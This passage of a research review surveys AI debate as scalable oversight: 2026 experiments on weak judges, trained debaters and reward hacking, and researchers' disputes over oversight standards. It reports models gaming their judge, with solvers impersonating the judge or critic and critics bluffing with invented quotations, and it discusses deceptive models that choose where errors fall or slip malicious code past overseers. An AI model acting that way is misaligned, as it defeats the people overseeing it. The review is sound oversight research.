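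Irving also told Reed that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent system. Experiments are limited too, because current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours. Tests on these models may therefore miss problems that stronger ones would have. He saw theory as one way to study those problems in advance. He hoped it would show which methods fail and why, and that companies would then try the more promising ones on their own models.

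Later theoretical work has followed up on both the protocol and the safety case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the revised notion of stability, which matches a known mathematical quantity called fractional block sensitivity. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can reveal information in the transcript that they should not disclose. A safety case that establishes honesty would not rule out such disclosures.

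By then Irving had left the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* he called it his favourite job so far and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit there. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the Alignment Team had joined with Timaeus, which studies the theory of how neural networks learn, to form an organisation called Sequent. It has since become Resolution, and its founders include Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute.

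The new organisation, Sequent, announced a portfolio of theoretical and experimental projects, "all of which could fail", rather than focusing mainly on debate. It planned to use AI heavily to speed up the research, and argued that theory makes this easier because a proof is a good way to filter out unpromising ideas. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and is hiring theorists and experimenters, but it does not plan any large training runs. Testing a new debate protocol on a leading company's model would therefore still depend on the company.

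## Whether the judge, the debaters or the task caused the failures

When debate failed to help, each group blamed a different part of its experiment. NYU's researchers variously blamed short debates, judges who could look at the story, and GPT-4's poor debating. Google DeepMind blamed weak judges. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan suspected that models were not yet capable enough.

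Experiments published in 2026 give the weak-judge explanation the most support. They also show that debate can work when nothing is hidden and that training the debaters can help. But the causes interact, because a trained debater is better at finding a weak judge's mistakes.

### The same debates before different judges

The most direct way to test the judge is to show the same debates to different judges, as Carro and colleagues did in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten technologies that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The five human experiments had 507 participants, and more than 40 experiments with model judges produced over 75,000 verdicts.

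People answered once before reading the arguments and once after. The p-values allow for the number of tests, and the last two rows show accuracy before the discussion began:

| What people read | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate about the same claim | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
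| A debate, before discussing it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The significant result is weaker than it looks because that group started below chance, and guessing again would have moved its accuracy back towards 50%. Its final accuracy was also only about one and a half standard errors above chance, assuming 92 judges, the number implied by the percentages. The other three debate groups also improved, which makes a real benefit more likely. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussing the debate added almost nothing.

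Model judges varied much more. These results come from the "unconditioned" setting, in which the researchers gave the judge no belief about the topic beforehand:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
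| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Since the debates were the same, the judge must account for these differences. But a model that uses debates well in one setting may not do so in another. When the researchers instructed judges in other runs to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, GPT-5.2 gained only one point, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's problem may not be specific to debate, because hearing a single adviser also lowered its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041).

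The study isolates the judge's effect well when it compares models with each other, but less well when it compares them with people. People started near or below chance and had a lot of room to improve, while most of the unconditioned models in the table started above 84%. The debaters were also untrained, so better arguments might have helped some of the judges that gained nothing.

### What weak judges do with an argument

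In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The debaters chose their own positions, so none had to defend an answer it rated as wrong. When two debaters each proposed a solution, the judge could accept both, one or neither.

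Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. When the researchers removed all the speeches and showed the judges only the proposed solutions, accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition, so the judges were getting little or nothing from the arguments.

The worst results came from programming problems for which two copies of GPT-5-mini proposed solutions. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other and concluded that one must be right. They also found preliminary signs that judges tended to call both sides correct whatever the sides had argued.

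Removing the speeches isolates the effect of the arguments, but it does not show whether the judges or the debaters caused the failures. The judges may have been too easily persuaded, or the small, untrained debaters may have given them few sound arguments. Showing the same debates to a stronger judge would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Three months later the same two researchers, with Naman Goyal, published more encouraging results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They treated debate as a source of rewards for training. A proposer answers a problem and defends the answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels the answer right or wrong. The main baseline, open consultancy, was the same procedure without the critic. The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI.

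They scored the labels by macro-F1. For right answers and wrong answers separately, they calculated

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of answers of that kind the judge labelled correctly, *b* is the number it wrongly put in that category, and *c* is the number it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 44%.

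| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points (*p* = 0.23) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (*p* = 0.93) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
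| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so more computing power alone does not explain the gain. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points.

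In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without testing it. A review of correct verdicts found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one.

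The study hides nothing from the judge and uses untrained debaters, so neither condition alone makes debate fail. But weak critics and uncritical judges appeared in the same two pairings, so the study doesn't show which caused the null results. With only five pairings, other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern as a capability threshold for judges, but that threshold can't simply be the ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight by itself and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a judge much weaker than the debaters can still benefit if it can check their objections. This partly addresses the worry that debate might help only judges who hardly need it.

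### Debaters that nobody had trained

Some debate experiments failed mainly because of the debaters rather than the judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged which of two outputs was correct for a piece of code. The NYU researchers dropped the project in that form, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

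Elasky and Nakasako found a hint that better debaters would help. When they selected the best of four speeches in single-proposer debates on ARC-AGI, GPT-5-nano's accuracy as a judge rose from 72.6% to 80.1%. In consultancy, the same selection lowered the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 75.0%. The result was debate's only win among the 16 conditions. On the programming problems, selection raised accuracy about two points more in single-proposer consultancy than in debate.

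Google DeepMind's researchers went further and trained the debaters. Their study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, appeared in August 2026 and used competition-style mathematics problems. Training worked like this:

1. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as a critic, writes a short objection.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
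4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. The judge itself never changes.

The researchers compared debate training, which uses a critic, with training without a critic and with training on the correct answers, which served as a ceiling. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the small, 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

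The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which is useful to developers who have no answer key and so would not know when to stop training.

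An invented example shows how the reward can rise without better answers. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 wrong ones. Later, 70 are still right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 24 wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 72% to 92%, although it solves no more problems. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, which the researchers used to detect reward hacking, falls from 0.61 to 0.29.

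The evidence comes from four runs with a critic, three without and one with correct answers. The researchers estimate that debate almost certainly had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Training also made the critic less willing to concede. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did because conceding lost it points. Experiments that don't train the critic may therefore not show how a trained one would behave. This is a problem for the May study too, because its judges benefited from critics who were free to agree and had no reward for objecting.

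A trained critic can exploit the judge just as a solver can. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. The researchers think that players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

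Google DeepMind's researchers contrast their result with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained models on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model had nearly mastered before training began, so they had to restrict how much it could reason. Both studies found that debate training can improve answers, but their results differ on whether it makes the judge's verdicts more reliable.

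Another test suggests that better debaters cannot fully make up for a poor judge. Google DeepMind researchers used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers thought the judge might have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

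It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, an untrained critic was enough, and selecting its best objections added little. But in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that selection only chooses among arguments a model already produces, while a solver in training can learn new tricks that a fixed critic misses. The selection study's main analysis also covered only 28 questions and could not rule out a small benefit from selection.

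### Tasks where nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues found large gains from debate when the stories were hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found small gains or none when nothing was hidden. This made it reasonable to suspect that debate works only by giving the judge missing facts.

The 2026 results rule out the strongest version of that explanation. Three judges in the May study gained 7 points or more on code and logic problems that they could read in full, and Google DeepMind hid only each player's private reasoning in its trained debates. The human gains reported by Carro and colleagues are weaker evidence. The researchers gave the debaters no secret text, but Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew many facts about the technologies that its judges didn't know, so the debates may have worked much like those about a hidden story.

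Whether the judge can easily check an objection may matter more. On a programming problem, a critic can name an input that makes the code fail. On an ARC puzzle, the critic can point to a square that breaks the proposed rule. An objection is less helpful in mathematics when the judge has to decide only whether the final answer is right, because a solution with a flawed step may still end in the correct number. A judge who accepts the objection may have to solve the problem anyway. Google DeepMind's researchers say this removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

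The difficulty of the task also matters. Both GPT-5-mini proposers solved the problem in 82% of Elasky and Nakasako's programming rounds, which left them little to disagree about. On ARC-AGI both were right in only 44% of rounds, and selecting better speeches helped there. All these tasks have answers that researchers can verify, so the experiments don't show whether debate helps with research plans or value judgements, where a plausible objection may be much harder to check.

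### Debates that stop too soon

In the three successful pairings of the May study, removing the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues had already found that their trained debaters gained little from a second turn.

Extra turns seem to matter more when training or selection puts pressure on a weak judge. Google DeepMind researchers weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, less reliable with a critic alone, and least reliable with no critic. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no reply. In preliminary runs, the extra turn had not helped the stronger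 judge.

The arguments were not much better. With the weak judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed, and the solver answered in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the solver's reply. In the best-of-N study, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and ARC puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

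These debates are still short, with two or three turns in the training experiments. None of them narrows the dispute to one small claim the way OpenAI's rules did, so they provide little evidence on whether a much longer debate could settle a question that a short one cannot.

| Suspected cause | Who named it | Best test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot use the arguments | Google DeepMind | Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to people and to different models | People improved; models ranged from a 6-point gain to a 25-point loss. Strong support, though people and models started from very different accuracies |
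| The debaters are untrained or argue badly | NYU and Anthropic | Google DeepMind trained a solver and critic together in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Peak accuracy rose by 2 points and held up, but the critic needed word limits. Partial support, in mathematics only |
| Nothing is hidden from the judge | NYU, about its 2022 studies | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with open consultancy on fully visible problems | Debate helped in three of five pairings, so this cannot be the whole explanation |
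| The debates are too short | NYU | The May study removed rebuttals; Google DeepMind added one during training | No effect on untrained debates, but a clear benefit in training with a weakened judge |

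## How difficult each group expected oversight to be

Whether a flaw found in experiments is a reason to stop pursuing debate depends on what debate is for. The groups wanted it for different jobs, so the same problem worried some of them much more than others. Obfuscated arguments, for example, are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. They would be fatal to a method meant to supervise AI systems of any ability, but they might hardly matter to someone who only needs to check research by a system about as good as a person.

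### An exchange in July 2023

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI alignment plans, commented in the discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced OpenAI's Superalignment team. He said that, from a distance, interest in debate and iterated amplification outside OpenAI seemed to have fallen a lot over the previous three years. The fall seemed to coincide with the publication of the obfuscated arguments problem, and he asked whether that had made people less optimistic. He also suggested that researchers elsewhere might instead have left these methods to OpenAI and DeepMind and moved to more neglected ideas.

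Leike replied that he didn't really understand why many people had "updated so heavily" on the problem. He thought nobody had ever had good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, one of the tasks that interested his team most. His best guess was that scalable oversight would solve much, but not all, of the problem of aligning a roughly human-level research system.

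Leike had a different explanation for the apparent loss of interest. He wrote that people didn't much want to run more toy tasks or more experiments with humans alone, and that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little in the early days of GPT-4, he said. He added that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about versions of debate, but most of those working on it rarely posted on the forums Dai was reading. His account offers a reason for OpenAI's turn to critiques that is unrelated to obfuscated arguments. It is less informative about why the human experiments ended, because he joined OpenAI only afterwards.

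Christiano, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments with Barnes in 2020, replied that debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was now working on. He considered obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle, but saw little sign yet of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. He also doubted that the finding had been a major factor in what most people chose to research. He said work on debate and on splitting up tasks had mostly run into "more boring practical issues".

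His main regret was that working on this for GPT-3 had been "premature". He still thought splitting up tasks was a core part of the default approach at all the AI companies. He thought researchers elsewhere could reasonably emphasise it less, because it benefits so much from scale.

Leike and Christiano were guessing about other people's motives, though they knew many of the people involved. Dai had only noticed two things happening at about the same time. The exchange is better evidence of what Leike and Christiano believed. Both expected debate to have a limit, and neither thought the systems they would need to supervise soon were beyond it.

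### Leike's smaller target

Leike had already explained in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that he used to picture a once-and-for-all solution to alignment, but had come to think people only need a system capable and aligned enough to make more progress on the problem than they can. People would distrust its output and discard anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate. The system wouldn't have to point out every flaw it knew about, as long as people could find those flaws another way.

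This makes an obfuscated argument less of a problem. Leike thought the prime number example was easy to supervise, because people can be taught how a primality test works and accept its result as evidence. He worried more about a model with a reliable intuition that it can't support. Suppose it writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, but it can't show that the number is prime. An assistant model would point out the missing evidence, and people would throw the code away, whether the first model was right or was trying to sneak in a bug.

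If the code was good, going without it would mean that people had to use a slower program or do the task themselves. Leike calls such a loss an alignment tax. He thought even a large tax might not matter much for a research system, because the system would not be competing in a market with less carefully supervised ones. Leike's researchers would only have lost some time, whereas a debate meant to find the right answer would have failed.

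His argument depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. As evidence he used NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Reviewing committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that either committee is right.

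People who write conference papers also don't usually try to mislead the reader. Leike acknowledged that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't run a suspicious program to see what it does, rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

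Christiano thought he might disagree with Leike about this last point. Overseers can judge an action by its results, or they can judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Judging by results uses more of what the system knows, but eventually gives the system a reason to seize control of whatever measures the results. Christiano was therefore more interested in judging proposals. This requires overseers to rely on arguments, so flaws in debate would matter more under his approach than under one where they can test a system's work by trying it.

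### Average case and worst case

A method's average-case reliability is its success rate on the questions it will normally face. Its worst-case reliability is how well it does when an adversary, such as a deceptive model, can choose the questions or decide where the errors fall. Obfuscated arguments might be rare on ordinary questions but still available to any debater that looks for one.

OpenAI's human-debate team had a numerical target of 90% but applied a nearly worst-case standard, because it would revise the debate rules if even one dishonest strategy worked repeatedly. Under that standard, obfuscated arguments were a serious result even though nobody had measured how often they would occur.

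Radhakrishnan applied a different standard to Anthropic's 2023 experiments. When a reader asked why the judge couldn't abstain, Radhakrishnan replied that allowing it would make it harder for a dishonest debater to win, but might not be necessary. The team mainly saw debate as a protocol for low-stakes alignment, where average-case performance is what matters. In low-stakes settings, no single mistake does serious harm, so developers have time to correct the system with more training.

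Bowman, who helped write the plan behind those experiments, wanted a stricter standard. He expected a winning case to be close to a proof, and saw debate as a last resort for checking safety. Two people working from the same plan therefore disagreed about how much an undecided debate was worth. A low-stakes approach to debate also did not mean that people at Anthropic thought alignment would be easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted in late 2025 from a document for the company's staff, kept that warning in its title even though it described most current models as "pretty well aligned".

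Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan aims for oversight as close as possible to what a person would provide if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the plan was still the best place to read about the group's overall vision. The plan's standard gets harder to meet as systems improve, because their reasons become harder to convey. It also assumes that a fully informed person would judge well, since matching that person's judgement would not help if they still got the answer wrong.

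UK AISI is the most pessimistic about existing methods, since it considers none of them reliable past AGI. Even if researchers solve the obfuscated arguments problem, the proofs UK AISI hopes for would usually guarantee a success rate of only 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a small error tolerance. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls which cases fail.

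The institute's safety case for debate covers a less demanding situation. Buhl and colleagues argued that their research agent, which is only slightly superhuman, would be in a low-stakes setting if its environment was secure. When they posted the work online, they explained that an accurate training reward might be enough in such a setting, especially with a tight limit on the number of errors.

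| Group or researcher | System to supervise | Reliability wanted | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's human-debate team | Eventually, a system with superhuman expertise | Over 90%, with no dishonest strategy that keeps working | A layperson can settle one narrow claim |
| Leike at OpenAI | A roughly human-level alignment researcher | Enough to get useful research | With AI help, people can evaluate research more easily than they can do it |
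| Radhakrishnan at Anthropic | A model that knows more than its judge | Good average-case performance | A judge can learn from known answers which arguments to trust |
| Google DeepMind | Systems that may become more capable than people | As close as possible to a fully informed person | That person would judge well |
| UK AISI | Systems beyond human level; in its safety case for debate, a slightly superhuman one | A guaranteed success rate, even if the model chooses its failures | People are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions |

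Leike and the UK team both planned for a system that would do alignment research. They differed mainly in how much they thought developers should be able to prove about the method.

### A protocol that is right 95% of the time

Suppose that a debate protocol gives the right verdict 95% of the time. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A protocol that judges both sound and unsound proposals correctly 95% of the time could be good enough for Leike's purpose. If the system produces 1,000 research proposals and half are sound, the protocol accepts 475 sound proposals and 25 unsound ones, so one accepted proposal in 20 is bad. If only 100 are sound, it accepts 95 sound proposals and 45 unsound ones, so almost a third of those accepted are bad. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 90 sound proposals and two unsound ones. Leike could therefore tolerate quite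 a lot of error, as long as the checks don't all make the same mistakes.

Radhakrishnan's low-stakes standard concerns a protocol's effect on training. Suppose a protocol is 95% accurate, and the model earns +1 when the judge accepts its answer and −1 otherwise. If the judge's errors are spread evenly, a right answer earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns −0.9, so training strongly favours right answers. If the errors instead all fall on one kind of question that makes up 5% of the total, a wrong answer to those questions always earns +1 and a right one −1, so training teaches the model to answer them wrongly.

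To judge a protocol that is right 95% of the time, Google DeepMind would have to know how often a fully informed person would be right. If the answer is 96%, the protocol has nearly reached the target, but if it is 99.9%, the protocol makes 50 times as many mistakes as it should. The group would also need the protocol to stay close to the informed person's accuracy as the debaters became more capable.

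The UK team's worst case is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a protocol is wrong 5% of the time, and an agent that takes 1,000 actions needs three particular bad ones to get through. If errors are random and independent, the chance that all three get through is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the agent can choose where the errors fall, it has 50 to use and needs only three. The protocol would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to leave the agent with fewer than three errors.

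UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs rather than relying on a single one. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would reduce a random error rate of 5% to about 0.7%. But it would not help if the judge got the same question wrong every time, which an obfuscated argument could cause.

OpenAI's human-debate team would have been pleased if judges were right 95% of the time, but not if the other 5% came from a trick that any dishonest debater could learn. Training would then make the trick more common, and the judges' accuracy would fall. Leike and Radhakrishnan face the same problem, because their more relaxed standards are safe only while models aren't good at finding their judges' weaknesses.

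### Dai on human judgement and the burden of proof

All of these targets depend on human judgement at some point, and Dai doubts that this judgement is good enough. The ideal behind iterated amplification is a huge tree of people who each pass subquestions to others. In the 2023 exchange, Dai asked Christiano why anyone should build AI to imitate such a tree when human reasoning is so unreliable. He said that people are overconfident about almost everything, including ethics, and that most professional decision theorists apparently favour a theory he considers mistaken.

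Dai raised a related worry with Irving in 2025. He thought that where philosophy ends up depends heavily on the path it takes, because people accept wrong arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Western philosophy split into analytic and continental traditions, and within the analytic tradition experts still confidently disagree and rarely change their minds. He hoped that people could make progress if left to themselves, but thought the process probably couldn't withstand much outside pressure. Debate training would apply such pressure, since it rewards a model for finding whatever persuades people.

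Irving answered this worry by comparing philosophy to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to appear long before anyone had relativity or quantum theory. He thought philosophy similarly had specific cases in which older theories fail, and several proposed replacements. Dai thought decision theory was much more confusing than that.

Another participant separated two kinds of question. Some have a right answer that takes a lot of work to find. Questions like these also come up in technical subjects, probably sooner, so a general solution should cover philosophy too. Others, including much of ethics, have no right answer, and people have to decide what they want. The participant agreed that deciding badly could waste most of the future's value, but thought this was a separate problem from making debate work.

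That is a fair defence of debate as a technical project. It helps Leike less, because he wanted AI to help work out the basic concepts of alignment research, which he thought still needed to "sort out its fundamentals". Alignment researchers disagree about what counts as progress, so it may be hard to tell whether the human judges are reliable.

Dai also wrote that the burden of proof in practice fell on sceptics, who had to find convincing arguments to stop AI companies from following their plans. He thought the companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher within four years. If their approach failed, they would either have a misaligned human-level system or soon be able to build a human-level system without knowing how to align it.

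Leike had written that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. He and Dai agree on who bears that burden, but Leike applies it to each system once it exists, while Dai wanted better foundations before anyone set out to build one. Christiano expected the danger of AI systems taking control to be small in the near future, and thought developers could very plausibly get huge amounts of research out of them before that danger became significant. He hoped OpenAI would measure the danger well enough to settle some of these questions by experiment.

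OpenAI had itself acknowledged that this order of events might not hold. Its alignment plan admitted that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". In late 2022, Rob's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* relayed praise from two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for OpenAI's decision to publish the plan, and invited criticism of it. One commenter quoted the admission and objected that OpenAI had not said how it would notice if this was true. They wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a way to change course. UK AISI's practice of writing a safety case before the method is ready comes closer to this, because it makes the unproven assumptions public.

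### Wentworth on splitting problems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that people are bad at splitting hard problems into parts, so a method that needs them to do it will probably fail. Wentworth gave this argument in response to "the debate etc part" of OpenAI's plan in the discussion that Rob started. He called the essay an uncharitable rant and warned that he didn't endorse all of it on reflection.

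He compared amplification to an infinite bureaucracy. Most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, he wrote, but large organisations still work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work into parts that make sense on their own. He compared debate to an extremely long jury trial and remarked sarcastically that juries are not famous for their accuracy. Bowman had used the trial comparison in favour of debate.

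Wentworth's main experimental evidence came from Ought, an organisation that tested whether people could solve problems in small pieces. Participants took turns on a programming puzzle, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next person. According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, people spent most of their time catching up and kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

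Some work splits well, as on production lines and in competitive markets. But a method that relies on splitting has to work on nearly all the subproblems of alignment, because a single subproblem that can't be divided may spoil the whole result.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the comparison with bureaucracies leaves out several advantages of AI systems:

- People in a bureaucracy often don't share its goals, while copies of one model could all be trying to do the same task.
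- Developers could design a sophisticated way of working together once and give it to every copy, but an organisation has to train each employee.
- If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation can.

Wentworth accepted the second point, but said that if so much depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. He was unimpressed by the third, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah had also predicted that Ought's relay would go badly. He guessed that a hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take one person, and he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns. Because he expected the failure, it doesn't count much against his view, but it also doesn't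 support the idea that splitting a problem among people works.

Dai was sceptical of amplification overall but partly defended it on this point. He argued that economic theories of why organisations are inefficient depend on their members having different interests, so the problems might largely disappear among identical copies. Wentworth replied that even well-meaning people pass on messages because they are catchy, whether or not they are true, so in a large enough tree the catchiest messages would reach the top.

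Debate avoids part of this problem because the debaters divide up the argument and the judge has to assess only one piece. In the discussion of the 2024 review by Shah and colleagues, a sceptic gave the example of an inventor's machine and pointed out that the judge wouldn't understand the ideas needed to rule it out, such as entropy. The reply was that a main point of debate is to oversee claims without having to make the judge understand them. The argument against the machine would consist of several claims, and the debate would continue on one that the inventor disputed while the judge ignored the rest.

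OpenAI's human-debate rules and the UK institute's prover-estimator protocol both need arguments whose pieces make sense separately, so Wentworth's objection is serious for them. It matters less for OpenAI's critiques and for the Anthropic-NYU plan, in which the judge assesses the whole case. Christiano pointed out that Leike's approach didn't depend on a tree of people reasoning well. Leike wanted to know whether a smart system could sneak malicious code past a motivated person who had an equally smart assistant. Researchers can test that directly on current models, but a good result would not show that the person and assistant would still catch malicious code from a much more capable system.
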